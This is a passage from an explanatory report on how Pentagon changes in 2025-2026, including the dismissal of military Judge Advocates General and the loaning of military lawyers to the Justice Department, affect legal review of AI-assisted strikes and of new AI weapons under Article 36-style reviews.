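By then, pressure to act was growing from commanders, who supported the plan, and from Congress, which was asking about civilian deaths in Iran and Yemen. But Hegseth had not approved the restoration plan when NPR reported on it on August 31, 2026, and no approval had become public by early October. Even if he approves it, the commands will have to find and train specialists again, which was one of the programme's main difficulties the first time.

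## What changed in the military's legal corps?

In February 2025, while officials were drafting options for closing the civilian harm programme, Hegseth began replacing the military's top lawyers. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a corps of lawyers, called judge advocates, headed by a Judge Advocate General. The administration has since lent military lawyers to the Justice Department, and Hegseth has ordered two reviews of military legal work. Some of these changes concern courts-martial, the military's criminal trials, and have little to do with choosing targets.

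### The removals of February 21, 2025

Hegseth fired two Judge Advocates General that evening, Lieutenant General Joseph Berger of the Army and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer of the Air Force. Later accounts, including Rutledge's *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (ProPublica, July 2026), often put the number at three, but the Navy's Judge Advocate General, Vice Admiral Christopher French, had already left. He unexpectedly asked to retire in December 2024, after three months in the job, according to *For first time since 1878, Navy taps Marine as top uniformed lawyer*, a Navy Times report reposted by NavyCRF. The incoming administration had planned to replace him anyway.

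Rear Admiral Lia Reynolds was already doing French's job. She kept it on February 21, according to *'People Are Very Scared'*, a Military.com article published a few days later. She remained acting chief until August 2025. The miscount probably arose because all three posts then lacked a permanent holder and Hegseth was looking for candidates to fill them.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* quotes the reasons he gave. On February 23 he told Fox News that he wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and are not "roadblocks to anything". The next day he said he meant "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief". He did not name an order that either officer had obstructed.

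The disputes that reporters have traced concerned domestic matters, not targets. *How the Pentagon sidelined lawyers while testing the legal limits*, Bertrand's report for CNN, describes Berger's last weeks in office. In late January he doubted whether Texas National Guard soldiers had the training for immigration enforcement, and the Pentagon's acting general counsel told him to stop meddling in state affairs. In February his office questioned the legality of firing large numbers of probationary civilian employees. Then a right-wing social media account accused him of breaking Hegseth's rules against diversity programmes, which the Army denied. Hegseth fired him a week later. No comparable account exists for Plummer.

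Hegseth's quarrel with military lawyers began when he led a platoon in Iraq. He has written that in 2005, lawyers in Baghdad told soldiers not to shoot a man carrying a rocket-propelled grenade unless he pointed it at them and meant to fire. Some former judge advocates share part of the complaint. Charles Pede, a former Army Judge Advocate General, warned in 2021 that commanders and lawyers had spent nearly 20 years under counterterrorism rules stricter than the law of war and could confuse the two.

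That argument is a reason to change the rules of engagement, which a defense secretary can do without firing anyone. Charles Dunlap, a former deputy Judge Advocate General of the Air Force, pointed out that lawyers advise on those rules, while civilian and military leaders set them. Tim Parlatore, Hegseth's personal lawyer, defended the firings differently, saying that recent heads of the Navy's corps had led it badly. His clearest example was a former chief who, a military appeals court found in 2018, had unlawfully interfered in a rape case. But that case was a court-martial, and the Navy was the one service where Hegseth had no permanent chief to fire.

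### What a Judge Advocate General controls

The removals' effect on targeting depends on what these officers do. The U.S. Air Force's official biography *Lieutenant General Charles L. Plummer* describes a job that mostly involves running a large legal organisation. Plummer advised the Air Force secretary and the heads of the Air Force and Space Force. He also directed all of their judge advocates, more than 2,200 people including reservists, whose work covers criminal trials and civil litigation as well as operations and international law.

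The post also gives its holder influence over careers. In April 2026, *Judge Advocate General of the Navy Visits CNRC* (Sapien, 2026) described the Navy's new Judge Advocate General touring its personnel and recruiting offices to learn about recruiting, retention and the assignment of lawyers.

The judge advocates who serve with each command give the advice on strikes. A Judge Advocate General does not normally approve or review individual strikes, so firing Plummer did not remove a lawyer from any operations centre.

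The removals could still affect operations gradually. The head of a corps influences which officers go to the busiest commands, what they learn beforehand, and whether a lawyer who tells a general "no" can count on support from superiors. A defense official familiar with Hegseth's thinking told CNN that the firings were an easy way to put the whole corps "on notice". Two serving judge advocates said they had grown nervous about voicing independent opinions. Another found the pressure unsurprising, because top military lawyers have always had to defend or oppose contested policies. These anonymous officers are too few to represent a corps of thousands, and it would take separate evidence to show whether such caution affects advice on strikes.

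Hegseth also lowered the rank of the three posts from three stars to two. The third star dated from the detainee abuse scandals of the Iraq and Afghanistan wars. Senior judge advocates had warned against practices later judged to be torture, but as two-star officers they were often too junior to attend important meetings. Senator Lindsey Graham, a former Air Force lawyer, led the effort to raise their rank. In 2016 Congress made the third star optional, so Hegseth needed no new law to remove it.

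He presented the change as a cut in the number of senior generals. Richard Harding, who headed the Air Force's legal corps from 2010 to 2014, said it would exclude the chiefs from key meetings. The detainee episode supports Harding's view when it comes to broad policy, such as who counts as a lawful target in a new campaign, because officials decide those questions in Washington. It is less relevant to a strike on a single depot, where the commander's own lawyer is already present.

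### The successors

Major General Bobby Christine, a National Guard officer, became the Army's judge advocate general on July 1, 2025, according to *Bobby Christine Named U.S. Judge Advocate General* (2025), a notice from NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors. He had been a US attorney and then a district attorney in Georgia. His previous military job was general counsel of the National Guard Bureau, according to the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense General Officer Announcements for June 26, 2025* (2025).

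Major General David Bligh took over from Reynolds on August 23, 2025, Military Times (2025) reported. He is the second Marine to lead the Navy's legal corps and the first since 1878. He had been the legal adviser to the head of the Marine Corps. Trump nominated Colonel Christopher Tolar, who was advising US Africa Command, to fill that job, according to the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense General Officer Announcements for June 13, 2025* (2025).

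The Air Force waited much longer. Major General Rebecca Vernon, Plummer's deputy, ran the corps until she stepped down in October 2025. Trump had still not nominated anyone by then, according to Defense One's *Hegseth fired the Air Force’s top lawyer* (2025). On December 15 he chose Brigadier General Christopher Eason, a Guard officer and senior federal prosecutor, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lamontagne Nominated for Vice Chief, Guardsman for Top JAG* reported. The magazine later quoted a congratulatory message calling him "Maj Gen select", which suggests the Senate had approved his promotion.

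None of the three is known to have left. Bligh was still in office in April 2026, and Christine's official National Guard biography, *Major General Bobby L. Christine*, gives no end date for his service. However, on November 18, 2026, the Pentagon announced the nomination of Rear Admiral Jonathan Stephens, the Navy's lead special trial counsel, as the Navy's new deputy, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Announces Nomination of Rear Adm. Jonathan T. Stephens* (2026).

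Hegseth had promised to open the posts "to everybody" and suggested that the chiefs had previously been "chosen by each other". Harding disputed this, saying that a promotion board picks the chiefs and that more than 90 percent of its members are not lawyers. The board typically includes one judge advocate alongside senior officers with command experience, and it reviews the candidates' performance reports.

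This time Hegseth's staff interviewed the candidates. Two people familiar with the interviews told Bertrand that the staff cared more about candidates' views of Biden-era policies than about how they read the law. The staff asked, for instance, about Covid vaccine requirements and transgender troops. Current and former officials called the questions political litmus tests. The answers Christine, Bligh and Eason gave are not public.

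The choices were less unusual than some officers had feared. An Air Force judge advocate, speaking to Military.com, had warned against pulling "a lawyer off the street", but all three were already generals. Christine and Bligh had also held senior military legal posts. The public careers of Christine and Eason involve more criminal prosecution than advising on strikes, though short biographies are weak evidence of what someone knows. Tolar's background suggests more operational experience, since he was nominated from a command that runs operations.

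In July 2026 another senior lawyer, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced that he would retire nearly a year early. He told Rutledge that his reasons were personal and that the job had kept him apart from his wife for two years. The chairman praised his advice. Former officers saw the departure as part of a worrying pattern, but no public evidence contradicts Widmar's explanation.

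### Lawyers lent to the Justice Department

In 2025 the administration decided to use military lawyers as temporary immigration judges. The usual figure of 600 is the number of lawyers the Pentagon could send, not a count of those sent. Bertrand reported a plan for "up to 600". Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026) put the number of approved assignments at more than 600. It also reported that the administration had sent dozens of military lawyers to work as federal prosecutors in Minneapolis and other cities.

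Two reports from June 2026 disagree about how many lawyers moved. Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, counted "dozens" in the immigration and prosecution jobs combined. Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, wrote that the Justice Department had used roughly 600. The larger number may simply repeat the approved total, which is close to it. "Dozens" is the safer figure until the Pentagon publishes a count.

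Losing 600 lawyers would affect the corps far more than losing a few dozen. The Air Force has about 1,300 judge advocates on active duty, so 600 would be nearly half of them, although the Pentagon was looking for candidates across all the services. The effect on operations also depends on which lawyers went. The Pentagon said it was considering civilian lawyers as well as judge advocates. Goodman (2025) reported in *Military lawyer swiftly fired after defying Trump deportation push* that at least one temporary judge was an Army reservist, whom the administration dismissed after the lawyer granted asylum at a high rate. Reassigning a lawyer who has just finished training to advise on air strikes would leave a gap in a command, while reassigning a reservist may not.

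A former senior defense official told Bertrand that the military lawyers' assignments were part of a plan to "get them out of the way". The administration said the Justice Department had asked for help. In March 2026, Hegseth complained that military lawyers were "stuck doing civilian side work", although he had authorised the assignments.

### Two reviews and a closed panel

He made that complaint while ordering what he called a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the services' legal offices. The Pentagon's own account, *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026), describes how he wanted to divide the work. Judge advocates would handle military justice, operational law, the law of armed conflict, intelligence law, cyberspace and contracting on deployments. Civilian lawyers under each service's general counsel would take acquisition, real estate,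 environmental matters, civilian personnel and most outside litigation. Each service had 45 days to report and six months to make the changes.

On paper, this division favours legal advice on targeting, because it keeps the law of armed conflict with uniformed lawyers and is meant to give them more time for it. Hegseth said that uniformed and civilian lawyers should keep separate chains for rating performance, to preserve their independence. Moving acquisition law to civilians could affect weapons reviews, but the published division does not mention those reviews.

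Critics doubted that this was the aim. "The intent is to thin out the ranks considerably," Sean Timmons said in Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026). The Pentagon has not published the outcome, which would show whether they were right. At least one service submitted a plan in April. In May a spokesperson declined to describe any findings, and in June Just Security's *The Armed Forces Need the Military Justice Review Panel* noted that the deadline had passed without public results. If the six months ran from the end of the services' reports, as Stars and Stripes (2026) described, the changes were due around the end of October 2026.

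Hegseth set up the second review in a memo dated May 8, 2026. The memo created a standing panel under Earl Matthews, the Pentagon's general counsel, to examine "all aspects of the military legal system". The panel sends interim reports to Hegseth, and no final report is due.

The panel's work overlaps with that of the Military Justice Review Panel, a body of 13 outside experts that Congress created to assess the military's criminal code. The Pentagon told the review panel to stop work in March 2025, three months after its first full assessment, and later reassigned most of its staff. Just Security argued that Hegseth was replacing independent oversight with a body he controls. The argument is strong for courts-martial, because the review panel reported to Congress and the law still requires the Pentagon to support it. But the review panel never examined strikes, so closing it did not remove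 a check on targeting.

The new panel has a wider remit. Its reports are meant to improve "military justice implementation and command advice", according to the memo quoted by Defense One, and command advice includes judge advocates' advice on attacks. Hegseth wrote that he did not intend to diminish the role of legal experts. Military lawyers who spoke to Military Times were divided. Ira Rushing, a National Guard judge advocate, saw many problems to fix, such as the nearly two years that boards take to correct military records. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force major general and judge advocate, thought the real aim was to loosen legal limits on operations. He said Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers slow battlefield decisions.

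Both could be right, since Rushing's examples concern discharges, records and courts-martial, while Lepper was talking about combat. The panel's recommendations would show which area it puts first, but none had become public by early November 2026. On November 4, six months after the memo, the Pentagon published an article that still called the review "forthcoming" in its title, according to Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026), a listing by a site that analyses political language.

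### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly left these changes in place. In June 2026, Republican lawmakers removed a provision from the annual defense bill that would have limited the use of judge advocates in civilian jobs, Novelly reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a milder measure that would require the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, to investigate the Justice Department assignments. *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the measure had bipartisan support. An investigation could establish how many lawyers were reassigned and which posts they left, but it would not return them to those posts.

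After Hegseth dismissed the general in charge of Pentagon planning, a congressional aide told NPR on October 29 that Congress was considering a broader measure, which would stop the Pentagon from firing military personnel without first consulting lawmakers (Summers and Bowman, 2026, *Another shake up at Pentagon as top general is ousted*). Negotiators had not finished the bill by then, so neither this measure nor Warren's investigation had become law.

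## Do lawyers still check AI-assisted strikes effectively?

Judge advocates still work in American operations centres, and military manuals still call for their advice on strikes. There is little public evidence that the dismissals of 2025 changed what those lawyers tell commanders about particular targets. Targeting software is a more direct threat to legal review, because it can propose so many targets that lawyers have less time to check each one.

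### What a lawyer examines when software proposes a target

In *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?* (2025), Dan Maurer, a retired Army judge advocate who now teaches law, quotes Army doctrine that gives the lawyer advising on operations a "dedicated seat in the operations center". He told CNN that the others in such a room typically include the commander, munitions experts, targeting staff, planners and logisticians, according to AlterNet's *Ex-JAG officer reveals how Trump's Pentagon officials breached 'red line'*.

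If Maven labels a building near the missile depot as an ammunition store, the legal tests are the same as for a building that an analyst found. The lawyer therefore has to ask what evidence supports the label.

The source and age of the information matter a great deal, because the label may rest on a satellite image from this morning or a database entry from several years ago. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a single intelligence database held the target lists, the no-strike lists and the text of target folders. One outdated entry could therefore appear in several documents that seem to confirm each other. The lawyer also asks for dates, because a storage site that the enemy emptied last month may no longer be a lawful target.

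The lawyer also asks the analysts what other evidence points to ammunition. Guards and military lorries would support that conclusion, but a high score from the software would not settle the matter, since similar crates could hold farm machinery. Even if the label is correct, destroying the building must legally offer a definite military advantage, which the manual defines as concrete and perceptible, not hypothetical. A person has to judge that from what the enemy is doing with the ammunition.

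To assess civilian harm, the lawyer reads the collateral damage estimate and checks its assumptions about the weapon, the time of the strike and the number of people nearby. An estimate that assumes an empty street at night is no use if the strike is delayed until midday. If the building also meets a civilian need, for example by housing the town's telephone exchange, the staff must weigh that need against the military advantage.

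The lawyer then compares the plan with the rules of engagement, which may limit what kinds of target forces can attack and who can approve a strike. Commanders may ask higher headquarters for permission because expected civilian harm is high. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, they also do so when a strike is likely to attract great political or media interest.

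The lawyer still has no veto. In *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*, Baker, Altenburg and colleagues (2025) give the usual summary as "JAGs advise; commanders decide" (JAG is the common abbreviation for a judge advocate). They add that the commander is choosing between lawful options, and that a good lawyer separates what the law requires from what would merely be wise. A commander who overrides the lawyer risks legal liability, Sean Timmons, a lawyer, told Federal News Network (2026). A lawyer's warning that a clinic occupied part of the building, for example, could later help to show what the commander knew.

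### How many minutes for each target?

Lawyers need time to answer these questions properly. Suppose a headquarters has ten lawyers who each work one 12-hour shift a day, for a total of 7,200 minutes. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and the lawyers divide them evenly, each lawyer has 7.2 minutes per target. If it proposes 3,000, each lawyer has 2.4 minutes per target.

| Lawyers (illustrative) | Minutes per target at 1,000 a day | Minutes per target at 3,000 a day |
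|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 21.6 | 7.2 |

The lower volume is realistic. Lyngaas reported that Erik Kurilla, the former head of Central Command, said the command had built a system that could handle more than 1,000 targets a day. The Pentagon has not said how many lawyers worked with the system.

In this example, the number of proposed targets affects review time more than modest changes in staff do. Losing two of the ten lawyers shortens the review of each target by about a minute and a half at the lower volume, while tripling the number of proposals shortens it by almost five minutes. At the tripled volume, the headquarters would need 30 lawyers to keep the original 7.2 minutes per target.

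The model leaves out several things that make the lawyers' job easier. Analysts and targeting staff reject some proposals before a lawyer sees them. Lawyers can also review similar targets as a group. If 30 launchers of the same type stand in an empty desert, the legal question is nearly the same for all of them.

Staff can also review fixed targets long before a strike. In *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, the deputy legal adviser at US European Command recalled joining the planning group for Kosovo in July 1998, months before NATO began bombing in March 1999. He belonged to the group that reviewed every fixed target. According to the Army JAG Corps, military lawyers studied detailed pictures of each potential target and its surroundings, wrote a preliminary analysis and listed questions for a joint discussion. The selected targets then went through several levels of command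 for approval.

Air operations still have time for some of this. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, staff build a prioritised list of targets for each day, and detailed planning usually starts about 36 hours before that day begins. A lawyer who examined the depot on Monday may only need to confirm on Wednesday that nothing has changed.

Lawyers can also give hard cases more time. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets are simple and take two minutes each. That leaves 28 minutes for each of the other 200. But if the number of targets triples and the same share are simple, each hard case gets only four minutes.

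All these methods can fail when the underlying information is wrong. An early review goes out of date if a clinic moves into the building afterwards. Group review can repeat one mistake across the whole group. Sorting targets by difficulty depends on recognising the difficult ones, and a clinic the software labelled as a warehouse in an industrial area would probably look simple.

The model also assumes that lawyers do nothing else during a shift and that proposals arrive at a steady rate. In practice, lawyers also attend briefings and hand over to the next shift, and they must answer immediately when the target is a moving launcher. The averages therefore show how quickly individual review becomes impossible when proposals increase without additional staff, but not how long a lawyer actually spends on a target.

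### Are lawyers afraid to object?

The Judge Advocates General whom Hegseth dismissed did not advise on individual strikes, so their removal could affect that advice only indirectly. Lawyers might fear for their careers, operational posts might lose experienced people, or commanders might pay less attention to their lawyers.

There is some direct evidence of fear among serving judge advocates. They described nervousness to Bertrand, and, according to Dawn (2025), one told CNN that the rule of law at the Pentagon had been "under assault since day one of this administration".

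The claim that fear has changed military lawyers' advice is still an inference. West (2026), in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, writes that the dismissals "could" lead judge advocates to withhold their objections. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, predicts that the chilling effect will reach junior lawyers at distant bases, and that they may stop pointing out even routine legal risks during planning. He made this prediction less than two weeks after the dismissals, too early for much evidence of their effects.

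No public case shows a lawyer softening advice on a target that software proposed. Such a case would be hard to find, because the record may look the same whether the lawyer had no concerns or kept them private. Keeping quiet would be especially easy when software proposed the target, because the lawyer would only have to accept the label and not ask how old the image was.

However, six months after the dismissals, the senior lawyer at Southern Command reportedly objected to the planned attacks on suspected drug boats. The objection suggests that the dismissals did not silence every military lawyer, although it came from an experienced colonel and does not show how a captain on a night shift would behave.

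### Does the law protect lawyers who object?

Section 7037 of Title 10 of the US Code forbids anyone in the Pentagon to interfere with independent legal advice in the Army. The ban covers both the Judge Advocate General's advice to Army leaders and the advice that lawyers in military units give their commanders (FindLaw, *10 U.S.C. § 7037*). Section 9037 contains the equivalent ban for the Air Force and Space Force (CustomsMobile).

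The protection for lawyers in units matters most for strikes. A chief of staff who ordered a lawyer not to mention the clinic to the commander would clearly be interfering, but a commander who listened to the warning and rejected it would not. The ban on interference also does not guarantee a lawyer enough time or a recent image, so a lawyer who is completely free to give an opinion may still know too little to give a useful one.

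It is disputed whether Hegseth broke this law by dismissing the two Judges Advocate General. Thirteen senators wrote to him in March 2025 that the dismissals appeared to be a direct violation (Office of Senator Mazie Hirono, 2025). They argued that removing the officers without good cause interfered with the officers' advice and signaled to every other judge advocate that their jobs depended on loyalty. They also warned that a lack of independent legal advice could lead to unlawful targeting decisions and misuse of emerging technologies.

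This argument is hard to support from the wording of the ban, which protects the ability to give independent advice but sets no grounds for dismissal. West proposes that Congress allow the removal of a Judge Advocate General only for good cause, which would be largely unnecessary if the ban already did so. Congress took a smaller step in the defense act for 2026, where it assumed that a Judge Advocate General can be removed. The defense secretary must now notify Congress and give a reason within five days of a removal.

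The senators would have a stronger case if they could show that Hegseth fired an officer to punish or prevent particular advice. His remark about "roadblocks" is the best public evidence of such a motive, but he did not tie it to any particular advice. No court appears to have ruled on the question. The dismissals seem to conflict with the purpose of the law, but the available evidence does not prove that they broke it.

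### Have operations centres lost experienced lawyers?

Lending lawyers to the Justice Department is one way the military may lose legal staff. Baker and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 military lawyers serve on active duty. The Pentagon could send up to 600, which would be 12 percent of that total, while a few dozen would be about 1 percent.

These totals do not separate out the lawyers who came from operations centres. Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, worries that the Pentagon is using judge advocates as prosecutors when they could be advising on the legality of military tactics, the ABA Journal reported. Her concern is reasonable, but many judge advocates work on criminal cases, contracts or soldiers' wills. Nobody can measure the effect on strikes until the Pentagon publishes which posts the reassigned lawyers left.

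Lawyers' experience is also harder to replace than their numbers. West notes that the services have career paths for specialists in military justice but no formal equivalent for operational law. Maurer told CNN that lawyers at top commands such as Southern Command are usually very experienced. A shortage of experienced lawyers would probably appear first in smaller headquarters, where a junior lawyer may have nobody nearby who knows how image-recognition software fails.

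Hegseth says his changes will improve the situation. In March 2026 he complained that military legal offices had become bloated and had "pulled critical judge advocates away from what matters most", meaning advising commanders in the field, according to Stars and Stripes. The review he ordered would transfer other legal work to civilians. If uniformed lawyers then moved into operations centres, commanders could get more legal advice on each target.

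That is possible, but it remains a promise until the review's results are published. Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026) reports that current and former military lawyers feared Hegseth wanted to weaken legal oversight of the administration. That is also a prediction. Counting the lawyers in operations centres before and after the review would help settle the disagreement more than either side's account of the motive.

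Even a successful review might not keep up with the software. At 1,000 proposals a day, adding five lawyers to the ten in the example would allow an extra 3.6 minutes per target. At 3,000 proposals a day, the fifteen lawyers would have half as much time per target as the original ten had at 1,000.

### Do commanders still listen?

Nominees' promises to respect military lawyers' independence are weak evidence of what happens in an operations centre, because a nominee would hardly say anything else to the Senate. Before he became chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine told senators that he had relied on judge advocates throughout his career, and he promised to respect their independence and protect them from reprisal. Earl Matthews, now the Pentagon's general counsel, also said he would respect the law on judge advocates' independent advice.

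When Hegseth polled commanders about the civilian harm programme in 2025, all of them wanted to keep at least part of it. That suggests they still valued advice that could slow a strike, although the poll was not about lawyers. It is only an inference that Hegseth's attacks on lawyers have made commanders less willing to listen to them, and no commander is publicly known to have ignored legal advice about a target proposed by a machine.

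The attacks on suspected drug boats provide better evidence about legal advice under pressure, though not about AI. They began on September 2, 2025, with a strike that killed 11 people, and by mid-November at least 80 people had died in 20 strikes, according to The Independent.

NBC News reported that Colonel Paul Meagher, the senior lawyer at Southern Command, disagreed in August with the administration's view that the planned strikes were lawful. Six sources said that more senior officials, including some at the Justice Department, overruled him, according to a copy of the report on Digitpatrox. Such operations usually go ahead based on the command lawyer's opinion, but higher officials can reject it.

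Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied this, saying in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that no lawyer at the Pentagon or Southern Command had raised concerns about the strikes. The sources are anonymous, and NBC could not reach Meagher. But their account fits a separate report carried by the Daily Herald, in which current and former officials said the White House had repeatedly "steamrolled or sidestepped" government lawyers who questioned the policy. Officials more likely than not overruled a real objection, though the details could still prove wrong.

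An official told senators that uniformed lawyers on the chairman's staff did take part in the legal decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*. Pentagon lawyers were reportedly deferring to a classified Justice Department opinion that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Disagreement may have become even harder after a February 2025 executive order, which declares that the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general are controlling for everyone in the executive branch. Maurer argues that no military lawyer can reconcile the order with the duty to give independent advice.

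The dispute was about whether the US could lawfully wage this campaign at all. A lawyer reviewing the ammunition store has a narrower question to answer, about one building in a war whose existence nobody disputes. A Justice Department opinion cannot establish whether that building is a clinic, so Meagher's reported experience is only indirect evidence about ordinary strike advice. Such an opinion could still affect many AI-proposed targets at once, because if officials in Washington decide that a whole category of people or boats is a lawful target, lower-level lawyers may be left checking only whether each person or boat belongs to it.

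Former government lawyers noted in Just Security reports that the head of Southern Command was stepping down after expressing concerns about the strikes. If those reports are right, the commander shared his lawyer's doubts, but his superiors did not.

The September 2 strike also shows how little outsiders can learn from knowing that a lawyer was present. After the first attack, survivors climbed onto the overturned boat. The Intercept (2025) reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, considered a second attack for about 45 minutes and consulted his top legal adviser, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi. He then ordered a strike that killed two survivors. The military's targeting manual lists shipwrecked people among those the law specially protects. Hamaguchi's exact answer is not public, so she may have approved the strike, objected to it or given more qualified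 advice. Although Bradley had far more time than the lawyers in the example above, it is still unknown whether the legal check worked.

### Were tactical lawyers ever a strong barrier?

Some critics of the dismissals hoped that lower-ranking lawyers would stop unlawful orders. Maurer thinks this hope was too optimistic, for reasons that predate Hegseth.

His argument depends on where an order originates. If a division commander is considering her own plan, her lawyers can review it and advise her to change it before she issues an order. If the order comes from above, she must presume under military law that it is lawful, and she can safely disobey only if it is patently unlawful. Her senior lawyer, who represents the Pentagon and not her personally, could be accused of helping her commit a crime for advising her to disobey. The lawyer should instead refer the question to the legal adviser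 of whoever issued the order. If the lawyers there approve the order, her lawyer will try to settle her remaining doubts.

She cannot easily turn to another military lawyer. Defence lawyers may not take her as a client until the military starts formal action against her, and the lawyers who help soldiers with wills and family matters cannot advise on such orders.

Guidance from the top of the military leaves a similar gap. *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire* (Bertrand and Cohen) reports that in November 2025 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, then the Joint Chiefs' top lawyer, told Caine that an officer who faces an unlawful order should ask to retire. Someone else may still carry out the order after that officer leaves.

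Maurer's argument applies mainly to orders for whole missions. He thinks a lawyer can help most with decisions that start inside the command, as when the command's own software proposes a target such as an ammunition store. The lawyer can ask for a newer image or recommend against the strike before the commander approves it. If a higher headquarters sends down an approved target, the lawyer has less room to question the mission, but forces must still cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Tactical lawyers may therefore help prevent a mistaken strike but do little to stop an unlawful campaign.

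Even that protection depends on having a lawyer present. Judge advocates became a regular part of tactical headquarters only after the 1968 My Lai massacre and reforms in the 1980s. Maurer writes that no law requires them to be there, so a defense secretary could remove them with an administrative order. Hegseth has said he wants more of them with commanders. Maurer has asked Congress to require their presence. That would prevent a later secretary from withdrawing them, but it would not ensure that a headquarters had enough lawyers to review the targets its software proposes.

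## Are legal reviews of new AI weapons affected?

A weapon should pass a review by lawyers at a headquarters before it reaches the troops. For an AI weapon, that review is the lawyers' chance to find out how the weapon behaves before anyone depends on it.

The Pentagon-wide rules for these reviews had not changed by August 2026. But Hegseth had removed the heads of two of the legal offices responsible for the reviews and cut the staff who oversee weapons testing. An older problem is that software such as Maven may never get a weapons review because it may not count as a weapon.

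### Article 36 and the American policy

Many countries review weapons because a treaty obliges them to. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it reviews weapons under its own policy.

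That policy is older than the protocol. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) described it in written answers to questions from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) about how American reviews work. A Pentagon instruction already required legal reviews in 1974. During the First World War, the Army's top legal office advised that new armour-piercing ammunition was lawful, though pilots hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.

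Because the duty to review new weapons comes from policy, the Pentagon can rewrite its review procedure without breaking Article 36. It would still break the law of war if it used a prohibited weapon.

The American policy is also narrower than the treaty. It requires reviews of weapons but does not specifically require reviews of new methods of warfare, on which lawyers advise "where appropriate". Using software to rank targets looks more like a new method than a new weapon, so Article 36 would cover it more easily than the American rules do.

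### How a weapons review works

The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Defense Acquisition System* (2020), known as Directive 5000.01, requires an authorised attorney to review the intended acquisition of any weapon or weapon system. For example, an Army plan to buy a loitering munition, such as a drone that hunts enemy radars, would trigger this review.

According to the 2017 answers, Pentagon policy did not specify when in a programme the review had to happen or who had to request it. But the purchase could not go ahead until the weapon met the legal requirements. Air Force lawyers conducted reviews "upon request". The process therefore depends first on engineers or buyers recognising that they have a weapon and sending it to a lawyer.

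The office that wants the weapon then supplies the evidence. As of 2017 the Navy had the most detailed list. It asked for a memorandum in ordinary language that covered:

- every part of the weapon, how it works and how many people it needs
- exactly how forces plan to use it
- its accuracy, compared with similar weapons that lawyers have already reviewed
- its effects on the human body and on objects
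- any test data and the conclusions from them

The Air Force asked for a description of the weapon, its intended types of target and its expected effects, with all the supporting tests and computer modelling. Under a 1979 rule still in force at the time, the Army asked for less, mainly a general description of the weapon, its mission and the damage it should do. The Army's Judge Advocate General could request more information, including from its Surgeon General.

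These lists suit an artillery shell better than a drone that recognises objects. The Navy defined accuracy as the ability to direct a weapon at a specific target. The radar-hunting weapon also selects the target, so it must be accurate in that too. It could always land within a metre of the object it selected and still sometimes select the radar at a civilian airport. The lawyer has to ask separately how often it selects the wrong target, and where the developers measured that error rate.

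The lawyer also has to ask how many trials the testers ran. If the munition picks the wrong object one time in 20, it still has a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 trials without a mistake, and about a 5 percent chance of getting through 60. Testers would need about 300 flawless trials to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in 100. If those trials all took place in a desert, they would be weak evidence of how the munition would perform in a city.

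With the evidence in hand, the reviewer considers three questions from the Pentagon's law of war manual.

1. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering beyond what military necessity justifies?
2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it belong to a class that the law specifically prohibits, such as lasers designed to blind people permanently?

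The radar hunter carries an ordinary explosive charge, so the first and third questions are easy to answer. AI matters to the second. A weapon fails it if its makers designed it to attack civilians, as with the bombs Japan attached to free-floating balloons in the Second World War. A weapon also fails if it is "blind", meaning that nobody can direct it at a military objective with any degree of certainty.

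That standard is low enough that a munition that picks the wrong object one time in 20 would probably pass, since its choices are far from random. The review is meant to stop weapons that forces could not use lawfully, and it leaves the people who plan and approve each strike to guard against ordinary mistakes. The Air Force's 2011 instruction excluded legal issues about a weapon's use from the review. A permissive weapons review therefore makes later checks more important, including the work of civilian harm specialists, most of whom the Pentagon has cut.

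If the weapon passes, the reviewer looks for rules specific to its type and may recommend safeguards. For a booby trap, a lawyer might advise training troops not to attach it to a religious object. For the radar hunter, a lawyer might sensibly recommend keeping it away from airports. But the reviewer cannot normally impose these safeguards alone, because other officials write the rules of engagement and operating procedures.

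A legal review ends in a signed legal opinion. SIPRI asked whether the opinion is binding and whether anyone can appeal it. The Pentagon answered both questions by saying that an attorney provides an opinion and that buying an unlawful weapon would be contrary to policy. A negative opinion should therefore stop a purchase, but the Pentagon did not say who would settle a dispute about it.

### Extra approval for autonomous weapons

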